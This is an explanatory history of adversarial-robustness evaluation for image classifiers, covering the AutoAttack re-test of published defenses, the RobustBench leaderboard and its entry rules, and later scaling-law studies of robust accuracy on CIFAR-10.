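These compromises let researchers testing different defenses run the same attack, without accidentally weakening it through a bad step size or too few restarts. Croce and Hein did not claim that the settings would be sufficient for every model. In September 2021, the developers added automatic checks to flag cases where the standard version might not be suitable, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

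## What the 2020 re-test of published defenses found

Alongside AutoAttack, Croce and Hein published what they believed was the largest independent evaluation of defenses to date. The first version, in March 2020, covered 33 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. By August they had extended it to 49 and replaced two of AutoAttack's untargeted attacks with targeted ones, APGD-T and FAB-T. They also ran nine evaluations of defenses with random outputs.

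The models came from 35 sources, nearly all of them papers at leading conferences. Two of the sources were submissions that ICLR had rejected, and one was a software library. Most of the models classified CIFAR-10 images, and the rest used MNIST, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Croce and Hein ran the same four attacks with the same settings on every deterministic model, at the perturbation budget from that model's paper. Wherever possible, they tested the network that the developers had released or sent to them. They retrained only three of the 49 models, using the developers' code.

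### How far the published figures fell

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues, which scored 52.84% compared with a published 52.81%. For 13 models the published figure was more than 10 points too high, and for eight of those it was more than 30 points too high. All 13 were ℓ∞ defenses, 12 of them on CIFAR-10. For the other 35 models the difference ranged from 0.09 to 9.15 points and was under five for 27 of them.

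| Defense | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Published | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taghanaki and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 64.25% | 0.00% | −64.25 |
| Wang and Zhang | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.9% | 26.93% | −39.97 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), without adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.4% | 0.00% | −31.40 |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
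| Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62.5% | 59.53% | −2.97 |

Corrections of about three points barely affected comparisons between defenses. Carmon's model led Mądry's by 15.5 points both before and after the re-test. The much larger drops did change the ranking. On the published figures, Wang and Zhang's model was 4.4 points more robust than Carmon's, but under AutoAttack it was 32.6 points less robust.

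The randomized defenses did no better. AutoAttack's figure was lower than the published one in all nine evaluations, and by more than 10 points in seven. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net, which reconstructs each image from part of its pixels, fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. The JEM models, which Grathwohl and colleagues had trained to both classify and generate images, fell further. JEM-10, which had the highest published figure of the group, went from 47.6% to 9.9% at a budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein made adversarial examples for JEM-0, in which randomness has little effect, and reused them on the other two versions, including JEM-10.

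### Why the published figures were too high

Some of the original evaluations had not searched hard enough for adversarial examples, and more careful use of existing attacks would have exposed most of the problem. In Croce and Hein's comparison of PGD with APGD, ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, at the best of its three step sizes, lowered robust accuracy to more than 10 points below the published figure for six of the 13 models with large drops. One of the six was an ensemble of three networks by Pang and colleagues (2019), with a published robust accuracy of 34.0%. PGD reduced this to between 6% and 17%, depending on the step size, and AutoAttack reduced it to 1%.

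On the other seven models, PGD with cross-entropy could not have revealed how weak the defense was. Two of them came from the 2020 paper by Pang and colleagues, which replaced the usual training loss. The version with adversarial training had a published robust accuracy of 55.0%. APGD reduced accuracy to 55.9% when it maximized cross-entropy and to 44.6% when it maximized the untargeted DLR loss. Cross-entropy saturates on the version without adversarial training, so APGD-CE reduced its accuracy only to 85.6%. The published figure was 31.4%, so the original evaluation had avoided the worst of the saturation, but every image it counted as robust had an adversarial example that it missed.

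The table shows the remaining five models' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent. The three middle columns come from the March version of the study, which used untargeted attacks, and the last column comes from the August version.

| Defense | Published | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 69.36 | 49.43 | 40.60 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang, model 1 | 66.9 | 67.77 | 36.72 | 31.92 | 26.93 |
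| Zhang and Wang | 60.6 | 62.03 | 48.96 | 40.84 | 36.64 |
| Wang and Zhang, model 2 | 58.6 | 57.19 | 40.69 | 33.57 | 29.35 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23 | 54.80 | 48.41 | 38.88 | 34.22 |

In every row, APGD with cross-entropy came within 2.5 points of the published figure. The developers' results were therefore close to what a competent tester would have found with the usual loss, and many more iterations would probably not have helped. Changing the loss, or switching to FAB, lowered the figures by up to 36 points.

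Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation for this group in *Imbalanced Gradients*. An attack can succeed by raising the score of a wrong class, lowering the score of the correct class, or both. The CW loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, combines these aims, so its gradient is the sum of two gradients. If they point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, even when it doesn't lead to a misclassification.

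Suppose an attacker can move a single input value by up to 2 in either direction. Moving it up lowers the correct class's score steeply at first, but the score levels off before the classifier makes a mistake. Moving it down would raise the wrong class's score enough to cause a mistake. At the starting point, the correct class's score changes faster than the wrong class's, so a gradient attack moves the value up by the full 2, and the classifier is still right.

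Ma and colleagues checked this on four defenses, one from each paper in the table. They ran 20 steps of PGD with the full loss and then with each of its two terms alone. On all four defenses, raising the highest wrong logit and ignoring the correct one worked better than using the full loss. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, this attack worked worse than the full loss, as expected, because it leaves out one of the two terms.

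They named label smoothing as one of the main causes. This technique trains a classifier to give the correct class a probability of, for example, 90% instead of 100%. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also concluded that smoothing helps models withstand most common attacks without making them truly or stably robust. However, it found the imbalanced-gradients explanation too sweeping and offered no alternative. The evidence that these defenses were weak is much stronger than the evidence for why PGD failed on them.

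Untargeted attacks also caused errors. They usually push an input toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, though another class may be easier to reach. Comparing the two versions of the study gives a rough measure of the effect. After Croce and Hein switched to targeted attacks, AutoAttack's figures for the five models in the table fell by another 1.6 to 2.1 points, while those for the Mądry and Carmon models fell by less than 0.3.

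The switch also removed the only exception in the March version. Alayrac and colleagues had tested their own model with a variant of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, and had reported a robust accuracy of 56.30%. The untargeted AutoAttack gave 56.92%, so their own evaluation had been slightly stronger. The targeted version gave 56.03%.

Finally, many papers relied on PGD or similar attacks, so they had no other kind of attack to reveal when those failed. The clearest example on CIFAR-10 is the model of Xiao and colleagues, against which Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks. The problem was more common on MNIST, where a model by Atzmon and colleagues had a published robust accuracy of 97.35%. APGD-CE left its accuracy at 98.79%, which would have appeared to confirm the claim, but Square Attack lowered it to 90.86%.

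In the March version, FAB most often gave the lowest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Square Attack most often gave the lowest on MNIST. Square Attack got below the published figure for all six MNIST models but only seven of the 27 CIFAR-10 models. Across all 33 models, FAB got below it for 29, APGD-DLR for 28 and APGD-CE for 22. Each of the four attacks was more than 10 percentage points worse than the best attack on at least one model, so none was safe to use alone. With targeting, APGD overtook FAB on several CIFAR-10 models, including Mądry's.

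Combining attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy even where none of them failed. On Alayrac's model in March, robust accuracy was 58.20% under the best single attack and 56.92% under the four together.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr and colleagues, independently supports several of the collapses. It reported hand-designed attacks that circumvented all thirteen defenses it studied, including ME-Net, the Xiao defense and both defenses by Pang and colleagues.

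### What survived

The most robust CIFAR-10 models in the re-test all used adversarial training, and the top three also used extra data. Carmon's model came first, with 59.53% robust accuracy, and Alayrac's came second, with 56.03%. Both were trained with additional unlabeled images. The third, by Hendrycks and colleagues, was first trained on another dataset and reached 54.92%. The best model without extra data, by Rice and colleagues, reached 53.42% with ordinary adversarial training that was stopped before the network began to overfit.

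Extra data seems to have improved robustness. Ma and colleagues describe Carmon's method as an extension of TRADES with ten times as much unlabeled data. TRADES itself scored 53.08% at almost the same budget, about 6.5 points below Carmon's model. The two networks differed slightly in size, but Carmon's had fewer layers, and Croce and Hein found that larger models were not necessarily more robust.

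Many apparent advances did not hold up when re-tested. The study tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Of the eight with the highest published figures, five scored below the 44.04% of Mądry's model, from a 2018 conference paper. Those five, listed in the table above, had also looked unusually attractive because their clean accuracy was about 90% or more, compared with 87% for Mądry's. According to the published figures, the best robust accuracy had risen from 47% to 69% in two years. In the re-test, the rise was about 15 points with extra data and nine without.

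Croce and Hein tested far fewer models on the other datasets, and most of the corrections were moderate. The two CIFAR-100 models lost 5.1 and 9.2 points, and the two ImageNet models lost 5.8 and 6.8. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, none of the five models lost more than four points. These samples are too small to show that evaluations under ℓ2 or on larger datasets were generally sound.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

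The re-test left out defenses from several developers who did not reply to requests or could not supply a model or code. Nobody knows how those defenses would have scored, so the sample doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many published defenses were broken, although 13 large drops among 49 models is a lot.

Some of the published figures were measured differently from AutoAttack's. Some developers had used only part of the test set, and some had evaluated a different network trained with the same method. For JEM, Croce and Hein had to estimate the published values because the paper gave robust accuracy at these budgets only in plots. The largest drop in the study, from 64.25% to zero, was on one of the three models Croce and Hein had retrained. Different networks or test images could easily explain a difference of a point or two, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of 30 points.

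The term "published" applies only loosely to the 47.04% figure for Mądry's model. In *cifar10 challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited other researchers to attack a network they had trained, and listed the results. That figure was one of their own starting entries, from a single run of 20-step PGD. By August 2018 another researcher had reached 45.21% by restarting the same attack ten times, so most of the three-point correction was public before AutoAttack existed.

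AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. Models that many people had tried to break provide a check on how tight these bounds are. When Croce and Hein published the study, the best known attack on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model left it with 44.03% accuracy, and AutoAttack left it with 44.04%. For TRADES, the figures were 53.07% and 53.08%. On Mądry's MNIST model, AutoAttack left 88.50%, but the leaderboard of *mnist challenge* (2017) later listed attacks that reduced accuracy to 88.00%.

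This close agreement shows that AutoAttack worked well on ordinary adversarially trained networks. It is weaker evidence about unusual defenses, which fewer people had tried to break. For example, a later evaluation lowered the Xiao model's measured robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Croce and Hein argued that AutoAttack should become the minimal test for any new defense because it had performed well on all the models without tuning and with relatively little computation. They did not present it as the ultimate attack, and the re-test supports their more modest claim. Although a low score is conclusive, a high score means only that four particular attacks failed. Tramèr and colleagues reported that no single strategy would have sufficed for all thirteen defenses they attacked.

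Some researchers soon adopted the test. Croce and Hein (2020) kept a list of results in *AutoAttack*, the documentation of their code, and added new defenses to it. For seven of the CIFAR-10 models added after the study, the developers' reported robust accuracy matched AutoAttack's to the second decimal place, presumably because the developers had run AutoAttack themselves. The list also includes a model from the first version of a paper by Jin and Rinard, posted in March 2020, whose reported robust accuracy of 71.22% fell to 1.35% under AutoAttack.

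## RobustBench, 2020 to 2021: the rules of the leaderboard

RobustBench grew out of the list of AutoAttack results that Croce and Hein kept with their code. Croce and colleagues created its repository in June 2020 and published the first version of their paper that October. RobustBench added entry rules, results from attacks other than AutoAttack, and a library of downloadable models. The developers updated both lists until September 2021, when, according to Ecosyste.ms, they stopped maintaining the older one in favor of RobustBench.

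### Earlier benchmarks

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held competitions in 2017 and 2018 to find the most robust models. They closed on fixed dates, so their results covered only the best defenses of the time. The RobustML website had no deadline, but Croce and colleagues found that volunteers sent in too few evaluations to give a full picture of recent defenses.

DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform by Ling and colleagues, did run its own tests of many combinations of attacks and defenses. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that its results were misleading. The most serious fault was that Ling and colleagues had created adversarial examples for an undefended model and then tested the defended models on the same images. This measures whether attacks transfer from one model to another, but the DEEPSEC paper presented the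 results as white-box robustness. A white-box attack has to run on the defended model itself, even if the attack isn't adapted to the defense.

DEEPSEC also averaged results over attacks, but a security test should measure the worst case. The average combined different threat models. As Carlini explained, a score of 60% meant that an attacker who picked a norm at random (ℓ∞ half of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%), and then a random attack for that norm, would fail 60% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. Some ℓ∞ budgets were as high as 0.6, more than enough to turn any image gray.

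DEEPSEC's code also had errors. DEEPSEC reported that the one-step attack FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3, while Carlini's implementation succeeded on 66% with the same model. In another test, raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.6 made an attack less successful. That should be impossible, because an attacker with the larger budget can still make the smaller change.

Carlini (2019) raised his objections on GitHub. The DEEPSEC developers replied that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill and that nobody can prove a particular adaptive attack is the best. They added that users could run DEEPSEC's attacks on most defended models by swapping a model file. The dependence on skill is a difficulty for any benchmark, but it doesn't justify testing a model with attacks made for a different one.

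*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Dong and colleagues, avoided several of these faults by using the original code and trained models of the defenses it tested, but it covered only three ℓ∞ and two ℓ2 defenses on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues noted that it left out some of the strongest defenses and attacks, and that a few of its robustness figures were higher than those in the original papers. They found a similar problem in a leaderboard built on RayS, an attack that has access only to the predicted class, not the scores, and so tends to overestimate robustness.

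### The tracks

In late 2020, the RobustBench website covered only CIFAR-10, with 46 entries under ℓ∞ and nine under ℓ2. Each count includes an undefended network for comparison. By the time of the 2021 paper, *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, Croce and colleagues had expanded the site to seven tracks. The Model Zoo in the last column is the library of downloadable models.

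| Dataset | Allowed changes | Leaderboard entries, 2021 | Models in the Model Zoo, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 63 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 18 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Common corruptions | 15 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14 | 14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Common corruptions | 4 | 2 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 6 | 5 |
| ImageNet | Common corruptions | 7 | 5 |

Common corruptions are changes such as noise, blur and fog that can occur without an attacker. A program applies 15 types of corruption to the test images at five levels of severity. The score is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed change.

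A network trained to resist adversarial attacks can still do worse than an ordinary one on corrupted images. In an example on the project's page, Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, compared with between 22.0% and 38.8% for three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training does help, though, when results are averaged over all the corruptions.

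ImageNet was harder to standardize. Its usual test set has 50,000 images, too many to run AutoAttack on, so the organizers drew a random sample of 5,000 and used it for every model. ImageNet models also resize and crop their inputs differently, so attacks on different models don't search exactly the same space. The organizers treated image size as a design choice, like the network's architecture, and let attacks change each pixel value by at most 4/255 for every model.

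### Three rules for entry

A classifier can enter only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are, in general, not zero.
- It always produces the same output for the same input.
- It does not run an optimization loop while classifying an image.

The rule on gradients excludes defenses that round their inputs, such as thermometer encoding. Attacks that don't use gradients are usually weaker. BPDA often works, but someone has to choose a suitable stand-in for each defense, and a fixed test can't do that. Croce and colleagues also knew of no defense relying solely on zero gradients that was competitively robust.

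Randomized defenses such as ME-Net fail the second condition. EOT often works on them but is not always enough. If a model gives different answers to the same image on different runs, testers also have to decide how many wrong answers count as an error, so its score doesn't mean the same thing as a deterministic model's.

The ban on optimization loops excludes defenses such as Defense-GAN, which searches for a clean image resembling the input before classifying it. Computing gradients through the whole search is very difficult or takes a very large amount of computation. Attackers usually have to design a combination of losses by hand, so each defense again needs its own attack.

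### From submission to listing

Besides meeting these conditions, a defense needs a public paper, which can be a preprint. Its developers must also share the checkpoint (the file of trained weights), at least with the organizers.

Developers first run the benchmark function on their model. For CIFAR-10, it measures clean accuracy and runs AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images, then writes the results to a file. They add details such as the architecture, any extra training data and the robust accuracy claimed in their paper. The record for a model by Rice and colleagues, for example, lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack result of 53.42%. The developers then submit the entry through a form on GitHub. Those who want to keep their model private can email the checkpoint to the organizers, who list the result but leave the model out of the Model Zoo.

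The organizers repeat the evaluation themselves before listing the model. They test the developers' own weights, which avoids the mistakes that can come from rebuilding a defense. DEEPSEC had rebuilt its defenses from scratch, and Carlini found at least three mistakes in its version of Mądry's adversarial training, including a network that was too small and 20 passes through the training data instead of the 83 needed.

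The 2021 rules allowed a temporary exception for developers who had run AutoAttack but hadn't shared a checkpoint. The organizers marked their entries as unverified and could remove them if the checkpoint never arrived.

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on each of four models, using different random starting points, to see how much the scores depend on chance.

| Model | Track | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Time per run |
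|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 hours |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 hours |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 hours |
| Salman and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 hours |

A standard deviation of 0.018 points is about two images in 10,000, so a second run would rarely change a model's rank. The choice of test images matters more. With 10,000 images, a robust accuracy of about 60% has a standard error of roughly half a point, and many neighboring entries differ by less than that.

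The evaluations ran on graphics cards that the organizers' research groups already owned. Storing the models cost two dollars a month.

### Two accuracy columns

At first, the leaderboard had a single column for robust accuracy. When a paper reported a slightly lower figure than AutoAttack's, RobustBench showed the paper's figure and explained the difference in a note. By 2021 the leaderboard had two columns, one for the AutoAttack result and one for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. Anyone with a stronger attack can submit a result through a separate form.

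RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which can't be higher than the AutoAttack figure. Every attack gives an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so the lower figure is closer to the true value. The best known and AutoAttack figures are usually very close. In the 2021 paper, the top model, from Rebuffi and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its developers combined AutoAttack with another targeted attack.

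In *Initial Query*, Carlini pasted a later copy of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard into a prompt for a language model, apparently in 2024. The columns differed in 14 of its 95 rows. The difference was at most 0.13 points in 11 of these and 0.37 in another, while the remaining two models dropped by about 7 and 11 points. This gives some support for using AutoAttack as the default test, but identical figures may simply mean that nobody had submitted a stronger attack.

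### The reliability flag and the Xiao model

The 11-point drop was for the model by Xiao and colleagues, whose robust accuracy AutoAttack had already lowered from a claimed 52.4% to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that, within AutoAttack, Square Attack lowered the model's accuracy by more than ten points after the three white-box attacks had run. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues had listed a black-box attack beating white-box ones as a sign of a faulty evaluation.

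The organizers therefore reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of the one AutoAttack uses, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. They also added a note to the leaderboard that an adaptive attack had reduced the robust accuracy of a different network with the same defense to 0.16%. AutoAttack had correctly shown that the original claim was far too high, but its figure was still more than twice the lowest known for this network.

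After this case, the organizers added a warning to AutoAttack. It appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images in a test set of 10,000) after the white-box attacks have run. The leaderboard then marks the AutoAttack evaluation as potentially unreliable, and the organizers run further attacks or ask others to. In the 2021 paper, the Xiao model was the only entry with this mark.

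Kang and colleagues added a neural ODE block, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation, to Rebuffi's leading model. AutoAttack measured the new model's robust accuracy at 71.28%, which would have put it first on Carlini's copy of the leaderboard. The best known estimate is 64.20%, because adversarial examples that APGD had found on Rebuffi's original model also fooled the new one. With the lower figure, it ranked twelfth, behind the model it was meant to improve.

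The flag compares attacks with one another, so it gives no warning when all four fail on the same images. It also didn't cover every model. In the 2024 copy of the leaderboard, 32 of the 95 rows had "Unknown" in the flag column, probably because most of those models were added before the flag existed.

The organizers' claims became slightly more cautious. In late 2020 RobustBench stated that, with suitable restrictions on the models, it was possible to estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues later changed this to "mostly without".

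### The Model Zoo

By 2021 the Model Zoo contained more than 80 models, and a researcher could download and load any of them with two lines of code. Developers had often published model weights before, but each model came with its own code and way of preparing images, so comparing them took a lot of work.

RobustBench was meant partly to improve the testing of new attacks. Researchers usually tested attacks on the same two defenses, Mądry's and TRADES. The leading attacks on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model were by then only 0.03 or 0.04 points apart, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had overfitted to these models. A larger collection of models made it easier to check whether an attack also worked on other defenses.

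They used the collection themselves to study what else changes when a network becomes more robust, mostly with ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10.

One question was whether the models were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident about each of 100 images, it should be right on about 80 of them. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 4% for the ordinary network. It averaged 21% for the robust ones and reached 70% for a model by Pang and colleagues. Nearly all the robust models were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence suggested. Dividing all the logits by a suitable constant, which changes a model's confidence but not its predictions, removed most of the difference between robust and ordinary networks. Even without this correction,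 one ℓ2 model, by Engstrom and colleagues, had an error of 1.41%, compared with 3.71% for the ordinary network.

Another test used images unlike anything in the training data, such as house numbers and textures. A classifier should be less confident about these images, so that a simple confidence threshold can detect them. ℓ∞ models were worse at this than the ordinary network, and extra training data did not help them the way it helped ordinary networks. ℓ2 models did about as well as the ordinary network, except for one by Augustin and colleagues, which was trained explicitly for this and did better.

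The third analysis compared robustness between classes, which the paper treats as a question of fairness. Robust accuracy varied widely, and images of deer lost unusually much accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. The organizers measured the variation as the standard deviation across classes divided by the average, and concluded that robustness is more even across classes in more robust models. This result comes partly from dividing by the average. If the standard deviation stays at 15 points while average robust accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.25, although the gaps between classes are as large as before. The finding that some training methods produce more uneven results is better supported, because it compares models with similar average robustness. The main example was MART, a variant of adversarial training.

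All these comparisons use models that happened to be available. The models differ in size, training data and method, so the results show which properties tend to occur together but can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

### Do the rules bias the leaderboard?

The organizers valued a reliable evaluation over a leaderboard open to every defense. No standard test had worked well across the kinds of defense they excluded, so admitting those defenses would have meant either publishing scores that might be far too high or designing a separate attack for each entry. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the rules could discourage research on the excluded approaches, and said they would relax the rules once reliable standard tests existed.

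One objection is that the rules favor adversarial training, which produces the kind of deterministic networks with usable gradients that the rules require. In 2021 the best entries under both norms were all variants of adversarial training, and every network in the Model Zoo was a ResNet or a wider version of one. The leaderboard did not rank randomized defenses, however good they were.

But the rules don't specify a training method, and people did submit other approaches. Carlini's 2024 copy of the leaderboard includes a network designed for mathematical verification, with 32.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 32.24%. The true value must lie between the two, so this is one of the few entries whose robustness is known almost exactly. The copy also includes several defenses that met the rules but scored close to zero. Adversarial training also came first without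 these rules, in the 2020 re-test, which included randomized defenses. Those defenses did poorly even though weak attacks would have made them look better.

The rules alone do not make the evaluation reliable. The Xiao model met all three conditions, and the organizers also admitted Kang's, yet AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of both. Correcting their scores took the flag and additional attacks. Because of the restrictions, the organizers had to investigate only a few suspicious entries this way, which a small group could manage. RobustML, which ran no standard attack, had needed volunteers to investigate every claim, and too few did.

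The leaderboard can therefore support the claim that adversarial training works best among deterministic networks with usable gradients and no optimization loop, but it can't show that the excluded defenses are worse. Croce and colleagues accepted that randomness can improve robustness, and named Cohen and colleagues' method, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, as an exception to the usual failures. They hoped to loosen the restrictions, but a later version of the project's page, which includes models from 2024, still lists all three.

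## The climb of the leaderboard and its effect on research, 2020 to 2026

In the 2020 re-test, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier kept 59.53% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at the standard budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 73.71%, and its model still led RobustBench in April 2026. Most of the gain came from training larger networks on many more images, and the record holders since 2023 have relied on synthetic images.

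### The CIFAR-10 record

The table shows the main steps, with the best known robust accuracy from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the number of layers and the second is how many times wider the layers are than in a basic ResNet.

| Date | Developers | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
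| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| February 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
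| August 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| April 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Most of these steps changed several things at once, so the table alone doesn't show what caused each gain. But developers often submitted several versions of a model, and comparing them gives a better idea of the causes.

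Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label extra photographs, then added them to the 50,000 labeled training images. Gowal and colleagues also used extra photographs, but with a much larger network. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.87% with the photographs and 57.14% without them, so the extra data added almost nine points. A smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% with extra data, so the larger network added about three points.

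Gowal and colleagues also used weight averaging, which has since become standard. The developer keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it as the final model. In the version that Bartoldson and colleagues used, each update keeps 99.5% of the old average and adds 0.5% of the current weights. Two 2021 entries by Huang and colleagues give a rough idea of the benefit. With the same architecture, their model reached 61.56% robust accuracy without averaging and 62.54% with it.

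Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix, a form of data augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels to match. Their best model was 0.7 points more robust than Gowal's network of the same size. Nobody beat that record for almost two years, according to the leaderboard's current figures.

### Synthetic images

The next large gain came from diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Rebuffi and colleagues had already trained a WideResNet-70-16 with a million synthetic images and no extra photographs. It reached 64.20%, seven points more than Gowal's network of the same size trained without extra images, although CutMix probably contributed. Later in 2021, Gowal and colleagues used 100 million synthetic images and reached 66.10%, close to the record with photographs.

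Wang and colleagues used a better diffusion model, and their WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images. Gowal's 2021 network of the same size had reached 63.38% with 100 million. The quality of the images seems to matter as well as their number, although the two teams' training methods may have differed in other ways.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. They varied only the mix of real and synthetic training images. The network's accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.85% when it trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images and 73.77% when 90% of the images were synthetic. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of leaderboard entries, but it comes from one architecture,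 and transformers need more data than most networks.

RobustBench's "extra data" column doesn't count these synthetic images, presumably because the image generators were trained on CIFAR-10 itself. A model trained on 300 million synthetic images therefore gets the same mark as one trained only on the original 50,000. Among the entries whose notes list neither extra photographs nor synthetic images, the best is a 2024 WideResNet-34-20 with 58.09%. Rice's model reached 53.42% with the same architecture in 2020. Better training methods have added less than five points on the original data since then, and the result is still below Carmon's from 2019.

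### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated scaling laws to find out whether more computation could completely solve the CIFAR-10 problem. These formulas predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Developers of language models use similar formulas to plan large training runs.

The study covered eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of varying quality. The measure of quality was FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is lower for better images. One diffusion model scored 35.54 with five denoising steps and 1.82 with 20. The study involved more than 230 training runs.

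Their main formula, in slightly simplified notation, was

L = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^u / D^β + E(1 + FID)^v.

L is the loss on the test set, combining errors on clean and attacked images. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it sets a floor on the loss that scaling can't lower, though better images can. The estimated floor was 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for a hypothetical generator with an FID of zero.

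Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the size and data constants on images from their best generator, then fitted the quality constants on three other sets of images. The formula predicted the losses on two sets they had held back. They tried two other ways of estimating the scaling laws and reached similar conclusions.

The formula also gives the best split of a computing budget between a larger network and more images. The best network size grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as the budget to the power 0.52. With 100 times as much computation, the best choice is a network about nine times as large and about 11 times as many images.

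By this standard, Wang's record model was too large for its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images. It reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point above Wang's model, and takes less than a third as much compute to run. They set the 73.71% record with more training compute and 500 million training samples, repeating some of the 300 million synthetic images. They mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Real images weren't essential, since another model reached 71.7% after training only on synthetic images.

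The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy at about the same level. They estimated that training a network to reach it would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (basic calculations), compared with slightly more than 10²¹ for their own record model. Training at that scale would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

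The advice about network size has good support, because new models trained according to it did well. The plateau is much less certain, because predicting it requires extending the formulas to hundreds of millions of times the computation of the record model, and to image quality that no generator has achieved. The formulas also describe only WideResNets trained in one way. A better architecture could have a different limit, or reach the same one with far less computation. The accuracy figures behind the formulas came from a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give results about one point higher than AutoAttack's.

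### Can people classify the attacked images?

The threat model assumes that a change of at most 8/255 per pixel leaves the right answer unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 test images that their record model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the clean versions.

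The human participants classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44.12%. The researchers assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 attacked images right, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole test set, close to the plateau that the scaling laws predicted.

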